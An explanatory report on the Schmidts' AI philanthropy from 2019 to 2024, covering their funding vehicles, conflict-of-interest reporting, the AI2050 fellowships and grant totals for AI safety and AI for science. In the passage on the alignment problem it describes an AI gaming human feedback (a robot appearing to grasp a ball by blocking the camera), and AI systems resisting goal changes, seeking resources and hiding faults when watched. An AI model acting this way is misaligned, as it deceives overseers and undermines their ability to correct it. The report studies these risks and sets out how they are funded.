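# Eric Schmidt's philanthropic funding of AI research and AI safety, 2019–2024

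## Who gave the money, and through which organisations?

Between 2019 and 2024 Eric and Wendy Schmidt became large private funders of research on artificial intelligence (AI). Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and its executive chairman until 2018, and the couple's fortune comes largely from Google shares. In February 2022 they announced AI2050, their best-known AI programme, and pledged $125 million to it over five years. Their AI funding has supported both AI safety, which is research to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and in line with human aims, and AI for science, which is the use of AI as a tool in fields such as biology, physics and climate.

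The Schmidts gave through a private foundation, a limited liability company (LLC), a donor-advised fund and several subsidiaries. No single set of accounts covers all of this giving, and only part of it is publicly recorded. Announcements are also hard to compare with tax returns, because pledges cover future years, while tax returns show money already paid out.

### The foundation, the company and the brand

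The Schmidt Family Foundation, which the couple set up in 2006, is their oldest charity and the least relevant to this report. It funds renewable energy, clean air and water, and healthy food through its 11th Hour Project, and ocean technology through Schmidt Marine Technology Partners. *Risk Capital in Action* (2022), a survey of the couple's giving, put the foundation's 2021 grants at $95 million.

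Most of the AI money that outsiders can trace came from a different foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (the Schmidt Fund). ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* collects its filings, which go back to 2013. Eric Schmidt is its president and Wendy Schmidt a director, both unpaid. The couple give money and securities to the Fund, which invests them and makes grants, sometimes years later. In 2021 the Fund received $359 million in contributions and paid out about $36 million in grants, so a headline about what the Schmidts "gave" that year could refer to either number.

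Grantees mostly dealt with Schmidt Futures, which the couple launched in 2017. *Risk Capital in Action* explains that it was an initiative of Futures Action Network LLC, not a separate legal entity, and that the company drew on several Schmidt funding sources, including the Schmidt Fund. Schmidt Futures' *Frequently asked questions* still acknowledges that some of that money was charitable and some was not.

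The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation paid Futures Action Network LLC $11,036,128 in 2021 as "grant advisor", according to the Fund's tax return for that year, *Return of Private Foundation* (2022). The Fund paid universities and other grant recipients directly, and paid the company separately for its services. Applicants to the Fund's open programmes had to contact Schmidt Futures, at the same address in Palo Alto. Eric Braverman, the chief executive of Schmidt Futures, was also a director of the Fund, which paid him $580,800 for the year.

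The fee equalled nearly a third of the grants the Fund paid in 2021. It grew to $13.8 million in 2022, according to figures that the data site Intellispect took from the next return. Neither figure has a breakdown, and Schmidt Futures ran youth scholarships, broadband projects and a refugee fund alongside its science programmes, so there is no way to tell how much of the fee paid for work on AI.

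In 2024 the couple moved their science programmes, including AI, into a new organisation, Schmidt Sciences, whose *FAQs* describe it as an LLC with charitable status and a subsidiary of the Schmidt Fund. This resembles the old arrangement, except that a charity now owns the company. The Fund's 2024 return therefore lists the president of Schmidt Sciences, Stuart Feldman, with a salary of $683,667. What remains of Schmidt Futures now also belongs to a subsidiary of the Fund, Schmidt Futures Projects, LLC.

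The new structure probably makes the record fuller, though not complete. Schmidt Sciences' overhead policy covers any funding it "recommends from any source", so awards could come from outside the Fund.

### What the tax return shows

A US private foundation must file a public Form 990-PF every year. The form gives the foundation's assets and income, its officers and their pay, and its five best-paid contractors. Most usefully, it lists every grant, with the recipient's name and address, the amount and a short statement of purpose. It also separates grants paid during the year from grants approved for later, so it is a better guide to payments than any press release.

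The tax returns still give limited detail. The Schmidt Fund's 2021 return names five contractors but only counts the other 41 that earned more than $50,000 each. It identifies individual award-holders only by their initials. When a grant goes to an intermediary, the return may not show where the money went next. For example, the Fund paid $3 million to the New Venture Fund, a charity that hosts other people's projects, for the "America's Frontier Fund project", but the return doesn't show how the project spent it. The description of a research grant's purpose may be only about six words long, so readers have to guess whether the work was on AI safety, AI for science or neither. Returns are also slow to appear; the Fund filed its 2021 return in November 2022.

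A privately held LLC does not have to make these disclosures. *Risk Capital in Action* notes that such a company can give to charities, back political causes and invest for profit, all outside the transparency rules for nonprofits. Other technology donors, including Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, have also used LLCs. The Schmidts also don't have to publicly report gifts from their own bank account or through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor recommends grants. The sponsor reports the grant, but not whose account it came from. In December 2021, the couple used such an account at the Schwab Charitable Fund to give Yale University $15.3 million for a programme on AI, emerging technologies and national power, and the source of that money is public only because the announcement named it.

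In March 2021 the Schmidts announced $150 million for the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, to join biology with machine learning. It was their biggest gift through Schmidt Futures at the time. But the Schmidt Fund's total grants in 2021 came to about $36 million, so at least three-quarters of the Broad money must have come in other years or from another source. Totals from the Fund's returns are therefore best treated as a minimum for what the Schmidts paid.

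### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The Fund's spending on AI went beyond research grants. In October 2021 Eric Schmidt launched and became chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which makes policy recommendations on AI, national security and American competitiveness. SCSP began as a subsidiary of the Schmidt Fund, according to its *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). The board included Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary; Michèle Flournoy, a former under-secretary of defence; and Mac Thornberry, a Republican former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. SCSP was modelled on a Cold War study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led.

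SCSP's nearer model was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government commission that Schmidt chaired for three years at Congress's request. Its final report, in March 2021, urged the US to double federal spending on AI research and development, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Work had been the commission's co-chair, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became SCSP's chief executive. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had sued the commission to open its meetings and records, called SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission. Winters was hostile to both in *Playing Both Sides* (2022), but the overlap in people and purpose is clear.

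The Fund spent $2,046,073 on SCSP in 2021, when SCSP existed for only three months, and probably about $13.4 million in 2022, though the second figure is unconfirmed. The Fund's salaries for staff other than officers rose from $1.3 million to $8.7 million between the two years, which is consistent with such an increase. Bajraktari alone earned $579,500 in 2022.

SCSP has since become well established in Washington. In June 2025 its AI+ Expo filled the city's convention centre with drones, army officers and technology executives, and Goldman (2025) described Schmidt, still the chair, as a central figure at the event. SCSP may now be part of a different legal entity. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, a directory entry from 2026, places it under a separate Schmidt "operating foundation", but the Schmidt Fund's tax return for 2024 still lists SCSP officers.

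Adding SCSP's budget to a total for AI safety would be a mistake, even though SCSP's subject is AI and its costs are recorded in the same accounts as the research grants. Its purpose is to keep the US ahead, rather than to make AI systems controllable, and Winters noted an SCSP blog post that dismissed protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling".

### Conflicts of interest

By 2022 Schmidt was giving money away, investing in AI companies and advising the government on AI. That year, reporters began to ask whether those roles were compatible.

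On 28 March, Alex Thompson of Politico published "A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office", which drew on emails and accounts from current and former staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*, more than a dozen people in the office had been associates of Schmidt, and his charitable arm had indirectly paid the salaries of two of them. The office's former general counsel described significant ethical concerns about plans for Schmidt's organisation to pay for staff. Winters adds that the office's lawyers urged one official to withdraw from a fellowship with Schmidt Futures funding.

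A second Politico article, in December, extended the claim to more than two dozen officials across the administration. The arrangement relied on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets some nonprofits and universities, but not companies, lend people to federal agencies while continuing to pay them. The Washington Times (2022), reporting Politico's findings, explained that Schmidt Futures could instead give money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit think tank, which then paid the fellows. The public record of this funding has gaps. The Schmidt Fund's list of grants paid in 2021 does not include the Federation, so any money Schmidt Futures gave it that year apparently came from another source.

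Schmidt Futures responded to the first article the same day with its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), which denied any undue influence and called the reporting a misrepresentation. The statement said that philanthropies had helped to staff federal science offices for more than 25 years, and that Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the Federation's fellowship fund. It said that a neutral party ran the fund and that donors had no control over placements. Schmidt Futures also said that its staff had made no policy decisions at the White House and that the article offered no example of one. The White House said in March that officials had dealt properly with any ethical issues. In December a spokesperson called any suggestion that Schmidt influenced policy "false", and a spokesperson for Schmidt said he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements".

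The summaries of Politico's reporting are consistent with the point about policy decisions, since they describe access and salaries, not a decision that went Schmidt's way. The claim of distance from individual appointments is harder to accept. Grassley (2023), a letter from the Republican senator Charles Grassley to the science office, cites an internal White House email of August 2021 about Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. In it, a deputy chief of staff wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. Aidinoff spent six weeks as a Federation fellow and then became the office's acting chief of staff. The email shows that officials knew which donor was funding a particular colleague's salary, which a pooled fund under neutral management ought to prevent. It does not show that Schmidt Futures picked Aidinoff.

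The other complaint concerned Schmidt's investments. In October 2022 Eamon Javers of CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped to write AI laws without publicly disclosing stakes in AI start-ups, and a week later Kate Kaye of Protocol described his business interests in competition with China. Warren (2022), a letter from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, assembled their findings:

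- Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI, the field in which his commission wanted the government to spend far more.
- His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the US Air Force selected for up to $950 million in contracts. That is a ceiling, not a sum paid.
- The firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt chaired the commission.
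- He had personally invested in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI. He disclosed this stake to the government, but the public learned of it only later.

Warren wrote of the "appearance" of influence-peddling, and her letter does not identify a contract that Schmidt steered. She argued that a commission chair with these holdings stood to gain if Congress followed the commission's advice, whether or not he meant to. Congress did begin to act on that advice when a Senate defence bill set aside $75 million to carry out the recommendations. In *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, the campaign group Tech Transparency Project makes a related charge, that in 2019 his private foundation put $17 million into an investment that the group connects with Chinese AI, while he was warning publicly about China's ambitions in the field.

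Much of this dispute is about what disclosure means. Schmidt reported his finances to the government in a 38-page form when he joined the commission, but the government withheld the entire form when Winters's organisation asked for it. Nearly everything the critics objected to could therefore have happened without any breach of the rules. Warren proposed a law requiring agencies to publish ethics and recusal information for the members of their advisory committees.

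Schmidt publicly named some of his interests on a form for a May 2023 hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). He listed SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics and Rebellion Defense among the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser, and the Schmidt Fund and SCSP among his charities. He wrote that the lists were "not limited to" those names.

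## What was AI2050, and whom did it pay?

Schmidt Futures launched AI2050 in February 2022, about six weeks before Politico's first article on Eric Schmidt's links with the White House science office. Schmidt Futures said the programme would provide $125 million for research on "hard problems" that society must solve to benefit from AI. By October 2026 the programme, now part of Schmidt Sciences, had named 127 fellows.

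Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and James Manyika conceived and co-chair AI2050, a charitable programme that partly concerns the risks of AI. Manyika did research on AI and robotics at Oxford, spent 26 years at the consulting firm McKinsey, and had advised Schmidt Futures without pay since 2019. In early 2022 he also became Google's senior vice president for technology and society, according to the author's note to his *Getting AI Right* (2022). The launch announcement mentioned his unpaid role at Schmidt Futures but not his job at Google.

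The programme grew out of *The Age of AI*, a book by Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher, and out of a special issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI and society, which Manyika edited. Its "motivating question" begins, "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" AI2050 then asks fellows which problems people solved, and which opportunities they took, to get there. Almost any useful work on AI could be part of the answer, so AI2050 has paid for work on drug discovery and art installations as well as AI safety.

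### The ten hard problems

A list of ten problems guides the awards. Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, drew it up from earlier research, from projects that he and Schmidt had been involved in, and from conversations with people who build AI or study its effects. He calls the list neither comprehensive nor final, and last updated it in June 2023. "Solving" a problem has a loose meaning that includes making dramatic advances on it, or just enough progress to stay well ahead of it. In plain words, the problems are:

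1. Capabilities: overcoming the scientific and technical limits of current AI, such as weak causal reasoning, to build more powerful systems. These could include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.
2. Assurance of performance: making AI systems reliable and secure, and dealing with faults such as bias, false statements and leaks of private data.
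3. Alignment: keeping increasingly powerful AI, and eventually AGI, under control and compatible with human aims.
4. Applications: using AI to make great advances in areas such as health, climate, basic science and mathematics.
5. Economics: handling AI's effects on jobs, competition and the ownership of creative work, especially for people and countries that don't lead its development.
6. Access: giving countries, organisations and groups outside the AI industry a part in developing AI and a share of the benefits.
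7. Responsible deployment: working out how to publish, release and use AI in different cultures and settings, including when to make it open-source.
8. Geopolitics: preventing misuse of AI, and races between countries or companies that sacrifice safety, for example through treaties whose terms each side can verify.
9. Governance: helping governments, schools and other institutions to adapt as quickly as AI changes.
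10. Philosophy: finding out what it means to be human in the age of AI. Manyika quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted that people's lasting problem would be how to use their freedom from economic cares.

AI safety corresponds mainly to the second and third problems. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on all ten, using literature up to January 2023. It treats problem two as covering failures of incompetent systems and problem three as covering failures of competent systems that pursue the wrong goals.

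For problem two, the survey focuses on a system's worst-case performance rather than its average. A model may do well on data like its training data but fail confidently on unfamiliar data. One remedy is robustness research, in which developers add noise or variety to the training data, or attack the system with inputs designed to break it. Another is monitoring, which includes attempts to work out what the parts of a neural network do. A third is to run AI in secure environments on trustworthy software. Researchers have also proved mathematically that networks meet a specification, but only for smaller models.

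Problem three is harder to test for. Leech and colleagues give the example of a robot that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. A more capable system might also seek resources or resist changes to its goals, because both help with almost any goal. Leech and colleagues worry most about a system that detects when people are watching and hides its faults. Human feedback, then the main method of alignment, can't rule this out, since it rewards systems for appearing safe. Punishing mild deception might even favour systems that deceive more patiently.

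The first and fourth problems are instead about making AI more capable and useful, which complicates treating the $125 million as safety funding. Leech and colleagues point out that a whole industry already works on capabilities, so extra effort there may achieve less than work on the other problems, which have less money and fewer people. They add that faster progress leaves society less time to prepare. By their argument, some AI2050 grants could make the safety problems more urgent. But the categories overlap. A project to build a new kind of AI may be meant to make it safer, and according to the survey, unreliable AI is itself an obstacle to useful applications.

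### How AI2050 chooses its fellows

Researchers must be nominated for AI2050, through a process closed to the public, and can't apply themselves. Staff then manage the review and help to assess the candidates, according to an AI2050 job advertisement. In its published terms, AI2050 doesn't name the nominators or say how many people they put forward.

AI2050 awards senior fellowships to established leaders in their fields and early-career fellowships to postdoctoral researchers and academics without tenure. It usually reserves five senior and 15 early-career places a year, but has often exceeded those numbers. Awards originally lasted two years, according to an earlier version of Schmidt Sciences' terms, and have lasted three since 2025. Fellows meet once a year and can receive extra money for joint projects and computing. Schmidt Sciences promises that the work it supports will be published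 and open-source.

At least four senior fellows (Stuart Russell, Daniela Rus, Fei-Fei Li and Yejin Choi) had written essays for Manyika's issue of *Daedalus*. This suggests that being known to the people running the programme helped, but it isn't evidence of favouritism, since all four are leading AI researchers whom many other panels would have chosen.

The fellows are also concentrated in a few universities. Schmidt Sciences' directory, *Fellows Community*, lists all 99 fellows from 2022 to 2025. Twelve are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and nine are at Stanford. MIT gained another five in 2026 (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*). At the launch, Schmidt Futures promised to include researchers from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Of the 99 fellows in the directory, five now work in Asia, one in Africa and none in Latin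 America.

### How much the awards were worth

The best-known figures cover 72 of the first 99 fellows. Funding totals are also available for 22 of the other 27. Schmidt Futures allocated up to $4 million to 15 early-career fellows (Schmidt Futures, 2022) and, in 2023, up to $7 million to seven senior fellows, whose selection the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2023) reported on 3 November. The launch announcement gave no amount for the remaining five, who were senior fellows.

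Schmidt Sciences reported the later sums for the second early-career group (Schmidt Sciences, 2024), the 2024 cohort (Schmidt Sciences, 2024) and the 2025 cohort (Schmidt Sciences). *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) gives the 2026 sum.

| Cohort | Announced | Fellows | Total awards | Average per fellow | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 senior | February 2022 | 5 | Not stated | Unknown | 2 years |
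| 2022 early-career | November 2022 | 15 | Up to $4 million | $267,000 | 2 years |
| 2023 senior | November 2023 | 7 | Up to $7 million | $1 million | 2 years |
| 2023 early-career | March 2024 | 19 | Up to $5.5 million | $289,000 | 2 years |
| 2024, both tracks | December 2024 | 25 (5 senior, 20 early-career) | Up to $12 million | $480,000 | 2 years |
| 2025, both tracks | November 2025 | 28 (7 senior, 21 early-career) | Over $18 million | $643,000 | 3 years |
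| 2026, both tracks | October 2026 | 28 (6 senior, 22 early-career) | Up to $16 million | $571,000 | 3 years |

The averages combine tracks with very different award sizes. In the first two rounds an early-career fellow could receive at most $300,000, while the seven senior fellows of 2023 could expect about $1 million each. The $5.5 million available for early-career awards was slightly too little to fund all 19 at the maximum, which would have cost $5.7 million.

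Awards appear to have grown, mostly because they were made longer. With the two tracks combined, funding averaged about $240,000 per fellow per year for both the 2023 and 2024 cohorts, then fell to about $214,000 for the 2025 cohort and $190,000 for the 2026 cohort. A change in the mix of fellows doesn't explain the drop, because the 2025 and 2026 cohorts both had a slightly larger share of senior fellows than the 2024 cohort.

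The announced awards for 2022 to 2025 total $46.5 million, or 37% of the pledge. The 2026 awards bring the total to $62.5 million, or half. If the first five senior fellows also received about $1 million each, the total would be $67.5 million, or 54%. The five years of the pledge end in February 2027, and spending the rest would take between three and four more cohorts of the 2026 size.

The announcements link only about half of the $125 million to named researchers, but this gap doesn't show that the Schmidts broke their promise. They pledged the money to AI2050 as a whole, which also supports joint projects, computing, meetings and its own research, and the announcements don't give amounts for any of these. Some fellows may also have received more than their original award. However, actual payments could be lower than the announced sums, because most of the figures are upper limits and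 three-year awards from 2026 will run until about 2029, well after the pledge period ends. The announcements are therefore not enough to determine how much the Schmidts have paid.

### How many fellows work on AI safety?

The announcements up to 2024 describe 15 of the 17 senior fellows' projects, which is enough for a rough count. A project counts as AI safety if its main stated aim falls under the second or third hard problem, whatever the fellow's reputation or employer. By that rule, four of the 15 qualify:

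- Russell's attempt to build AI that is provably safe.
- A 2023 project to make AI systems more cooperative and aligned. The announcement doesn't name the fellow, but it was probably Gillian Hadfield, a law professor then at Toronto.
- Choi's methods for making AI reflect the values of different groups of people.
- Work by Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at Toronto, on rare but dangerous behaviour in AI models.

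The other 11 projects include research on employment, household robots and faster scientific simulations. The launch announcement didn't describe the projects of two senior fellows, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the philosopher John Tasioulas.

Including Russell in this small count is a judgement. His profile, Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, has the label "Capabilities", the first hard problem, although his project aims for a safer and more controllable kind of AI. Excluding him on the basis of that label would reduce the count to three, so the share is between a fifth and about a quarter.

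That share may not hold for the whole programme. It leaves out the 2025 cohort and all the early-career fellows, who make up 75 of the 99. Announcements up to 2024 described early-career projects only in groups, if at all. For the 2023 group, Schmidt Sciences listed alignment, robustness and interpretability (understanding how AI systems reach their outputs) alongside economics, online content and climate, without saying how many fellows worked on each. Only one early-career project clearly meets the rule, that of Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. At least five of the 99 fellows therefore had safety projects, and the true number is almost certainly higher. Dan Hendrycks, one of the fellows not counted, runs the Center for AI Safety, but his employer alone isn't enough to include him.

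The 2026 cohort has at least three more. Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University will develop ways to steer general-purpose robots away from unsafe actions and have them ask for help, according to Kohlhaas. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes the other two. Francis Bach of the French institute Inria plans an outside auditing system to determine when the evidence supports an AI system's action and when the AI should defer. Sahar Abdelnabi, in Tübingen, will study AI agents that trust one another too readily, which an attacker could exploit. Universities and research networks publicise their own fellows, so these examples don't reliably show what share of the cohort does this kind of work.

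### What the projects produced

Russell proposed to build AI with probabilistic programming. Most current systems are instead neural networks, which learn from enormous amounts of data and which even their makers don't fully understand. A probabilistic program sets out, in readable code, how events might cause one another and how uncertain each step is. Given some observations, the computer works backwards to their most likely causes. Because people can inspect the code, they could in principle check the knowledge the system uses and prove limits on what it will do. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, Russell said he wanted to draw effort away from the "completely mysterious systems" of the big technology companies.

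The published results are much narrower. Schmidt Sciences lists five papers from 2023 and 2024. Only one has probabilistic programs in its title, and it is about a method for making the backwards reasoning work. Another gives evidence that a neural network trained to play chess had learned to look ahead, which is useful for understanding neural networks, the kind of AI that Russell hoped to replace. The other three are about writing programs automatically, coordination between agents, and the theory of learning by trial and error. These papers don't amount to a rival to the whole industry, which a two-year award could hardly have produced.

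Steinhardt accepted that large neural networks would remain in use and looked for better ways to inspect them. His project uses AI models to find faults in other AI models, as he explained in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview. One method searches a large set of sentences for pairs that a model represents in almost the same way despite their different meanings, such as "a man proposes to a woman" and "a woman proposes to a man." A language model then generates possible explanations for many of these pairs, such as a failure to track who does what to whom. Since the explanations are often wrong, the researchers test each one automatically on new examples. If a vision model confuses left and right, for instance, it should also misjudge which side of a lane marking a car is on.

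The approach has revealed faults that people might not think to look for. For example, some models asked to make a text funnier also make it more aggressive, apparently because they represent the two ideas in similar ways. Steinhardt's Schmidt Sciences profile, *Jacob Steinhardt*, lists one paper, on how users can secretly retrain a model for harmful purposes. Nika Haghtalab, another 2023 fellow, was a co-author. Steinhardt also co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds public tools for understanding AI systems.

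Grosse's project deals with failures that ordinary testing is likely to miss. If a model behaves dangerously once in ten million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations will probably find nothing, but a popular chatbot could still fail every day. Grosse is looking for ways to put an upper limit on the probability of such behaviour without waiting for it to happen.

Outside safety, Rus used her award to develop liquid neural networks, which are smaller than most and can keep learning after their initial training. She also set up a company, Liquid AI. Schmidt Sciences presents Liquid AI and Transluce as signs of the fellows' influence, but it doesn't say that fellowship money paid for either. Both founders were already prominent researchers with other sources of support, so it is hard to judge how much AI2050 contributed.

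## How much went to AI safety, and how much to AI for science?

The Schmidts spent far more on AI for science than on AI safety. From 2021 to 2024, the Schmidt Fund paid at least $50 million for work that clearly uses AI in science. The available records for those years contain only one grant with AI safety as its stated purpose, for $1 million. Some AI2050 fellowships also supported safety research, but the tax records don't show how much. The couple's first programme dedicated to AI safety did not announce its grants until February 2025.

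### What the Schmidt Fund spent

The Fund's charitable disbursements (the cash it spent on charitable work) totaled $910 million from 2019 to 2024, according to ProPublica. Grants made up only part of that. The grant total below for 2021 comes from the Fund's own return. Totals for the other years come from databases that copy figures from the returns: GrantExec for 2019, 2020 and 2022, and Granted AI for 2023 and 2024. GrantExec dates each return a year late, which the table corrects.

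| Year | Charitable disbursements | Grants paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $68.6 million | $60.5 million |
| 2020 | $50.1 million | $36.3 million |
| 2021 | $60.2 million | $35.7 million |
| 2022 | $160.4 million | $81.7 million (disputed) |
| 2023 | $254.7 million | $195.3 million |
| 2024 | $315.9 million | $244.1 million |

The rest went on staff, contractors and programmes that the Fund ran itself. In 2021, for example, it spent $10.4 million on Rise, a programme for talented teenagers. Many of the grants were also unrelated to AI. The largest in 2024 included $10 million for the Obama Presidential Center in Chicago. Schmidt Sciences later announced the same amount for its first round of AI safety projects.

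Some published totals also mix promises with payments. Granted AI lists the Fund's "total giving" for 2023 as $374.7 million, but ProPublica lists that figure as total expenses. A foundation can record a multi-year grant as an expense as soon as it commits to it, whereas charitable disbursements include only cash paid. The Fund's charitable disbursements that year were $120 million lower than its total expenses.

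For 2022, GrantExec lists $81.7 million in total grants and Intellispect lists $122.3 million, possibly because Intellispect includes grants that the Fund had approved but not yet paid. Figures for individual grants are more dependable, since the databases usually give the same amount. However, they all copy the same tax returns, so their agreement doesn't confirm that a grantee received the money.

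### The 2021 return and the search for early safety grants

The 2021 return of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation lists no grants with AI safety or alignment in their stated purpose. The largest sums were $7.1 million to the Rhodes Trust for a fellowship for young scientists and $5 million for an emergency fund for schools.

Only two grants mention machine learning. The French research agency CNRS received $117,481 for M²LINES, a climate-modelling project. The University of Montréal received $211,500 to study gravitational lensing, in which a massive object such as a galaxy bends the light from whatever lies behind it. New telescopes will capture far more of these distorted images than astronomers can analyse by hand. Together the two grants made up less than 1% of the year's total.

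This count excludes a $1.1 million grant from the Fund to Entos, a company that combined machine learning with quantum chemistry, for a "chemical discovery platform". The return doesn't mention AI in its entry for that grant. Including it would raise the share to about 4%.

A looser definition of safety would not change the result much. The closest grants are $106,470 for a "TikTok Observatory" and $170,000 to train volunteers at voting-rights groups to recognise disinformation. Both concern harm that people do with technology, or that platforms do to their users, rather than the reliability or control of AI systems. Two researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tel Aviv University, received $500,000 each for work that the return doesn't describe.

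The evidence for the surrounding years is weaker. GrantExec lists only the 20 largest of the 131 grants in 2022. None of those was for AI safety, although $3 million went to a centre in Bologna that teaches executives about AI. For 2019 and 2020 it gives totals without naming recipients. One grant in 2019 was worth $25 million, over 40% of that year's total. No AI safety grant from before 2023 has been found, but the records for 2019, 2020 and 2022 are too incomplete to rule one out.

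The first grant with AI safety in its stated purpose came in 2023, when the Fund paid Meridian Prime $1 million for the AI Safety Fund, a joint venture with an industry body.

AI2050 fellowships are harder to find because the returns don't describe the research. One entry for 2023 records $558,000 for "2023 AI2050 senior fellow: K.C." through the H3D Foundation, a drug-discovery charity in Cape Town. Searching the returns for "safety" would therefore miss most of AI2050's funding for safety research.

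### The AI-for-science programmes

The Schmidts' largest AI-for-science pledge was bigger than their pledge for all of AI2050. The pledge was for the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship, which Schmidt Futures launched in October 2022 to support 160 fellows. Schmidt Futures' *End of Year Letter* (2022) reported a cost of $148 million and nine partner universities and research centres. The fellows are scientists and engineers who learn to use AI in their own fields, so most do not study AI itself.

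Payments to six of the partners appear in the databases:

- In 2022, Imperial College London received $1.45 million.
- In 2023, Oxford, Imperial, the University of California San Diego, Cornell and Toronto received $12.1 million between them.
- In 2024, Oxford, Michigan and Imperial received $6 million, according to Granted AI.

These add up to $19.6 million, or 13% of the pledge. The true figure is probably higher, because the databases show only the larger grants for each year. The pledge also covers years after 2024, so a low share by then doesn't suggest that the Schmidts fell behind.

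FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, received almost as much on its own. The Fund gave it $9.2 million in 2023 to speed up biological research with machine learning. In 2024 it gave $10 million for FutureHouse's "AI scientist" programme, which builds AI systems that do parts of a researcher's job, such as searching the literature and suggesting experiments. Impala, another database, gives the same total, $19.2 million.

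M²LINES grew well beyond its small 2021 grant. A climate model divides the planet into a grid and calculates conditions in each cell. Many ocean eddies and atmospheric waves are smaller than a cell, so modellers estimate their combined effect with simplified formulas, which are a major source of error. M²LINES researchers use machine learning to derive better formulas from observations and from very detailed simulations of small areas. New York University and Stanford received most of the $8.2 million traceable to the project between 2021 and 2024.

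Smaller grants in 2023 included $1.7 million for AI in research at Cambridge, and $825,000 each for two projects that used AI to study long COVID or look for treatments. These and the Montréal grant bring the traceable money for AI in science to about $50 million, or 6% of the Fund's charitable disbursements from 2021 to 2024.

This total leaves out grants for projects that use AI if the stated purpose doesn't mention it. In 2023, for example, the Fund paid $8.5 million to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for its NextGen Triggers project, and the stated purpose gives only the project's name. A trigger selects, within a fraction of a second, which particle collisions to record, and the project's researchers are using AI to improve that selection.

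Early reports of results were mostly counts of activity. In an April 2022 fact sheet, Schmidt Futures mentioned a climate model that learns automatically from varied data, and an AI tool that one of its science fellows had used to screen more than 10,000 proteins for possible cancer targets. Screening is an early step in drug discovery, and most candidates fail later.

### Convergent Research and Kyutai

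Two other large recipients don't clearly belong to either category. Convergent Research sets up "focused research organisations", teams that work for a limited time on one scientific tool or dataset that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. It began inside the Schmidt Fund, which spent $1 million on it in 2021 and about $4.4 million in 2022. Its chief executive, Adam Marblestone, was an officer of the Fund in both years.

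Convergent Research then became a separate nonprofit. On 31 December 2022 the Fund gave it $8.2 million in cash and a stake worth $964,687 in the company that had housed it, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*. The Fund granted it another $15.8 million in 2023 and $8 million in 2024. Impala puts Convergent Research's total from the Fund at $67 million, about twice the sum of these grants, so the shorter lists may omit some.

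Only part of this money counts as AI for science. In 2021 the Fund's best-paid employees included the head of a neuroscience project and the co-director of a biology project. Both projects were probably early Convergent Research teams. The stated purpose of the later grants is focused research in general, with no breakdown of how much of it uses AI.

Kyutai, a laboratory in Paris, does research on AI itself and publishes its models as open source. The Fund paid $11 million towards its endowment in 2023 and $10.4 million in general support in 2024. The total of $21.4 million is more than FutureHouse received, and it counts as funding for general AI research. Kyutai's work is closest to the first of AI2050's ten hard problems, which is about making AI more capable.

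### The AI Safety Science programme

The Schmidts' first programme specifically for AI safety began in 2024, soon after they founded Schmidt Sciences. In its *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (September 2024), Schmidt Sciences acknowledged that "AI safety" has no agreed definition and adopted a broad one, covering any behaviour of AI systems that might cause harm and the techniques for preventing it.

The programme concentrated on testing. Developers usually test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A model may score well because it is safe, or only because the benchmark missed its faults. Schmidt Sciences wanted methods with a firmer scientific basis that developers could use in practice.

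In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects to share $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) named three of the researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. The program's broad definition of safety allowed it to include both Bengio, who has warned that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and Narayanan, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, who doubts many such predictions.

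The grantees also received computing support from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models. University researchers often can't afford either. But some grantees may therefore have been testing the models of a company that was supporting their work, and Kolter sat on OpenAI's board.

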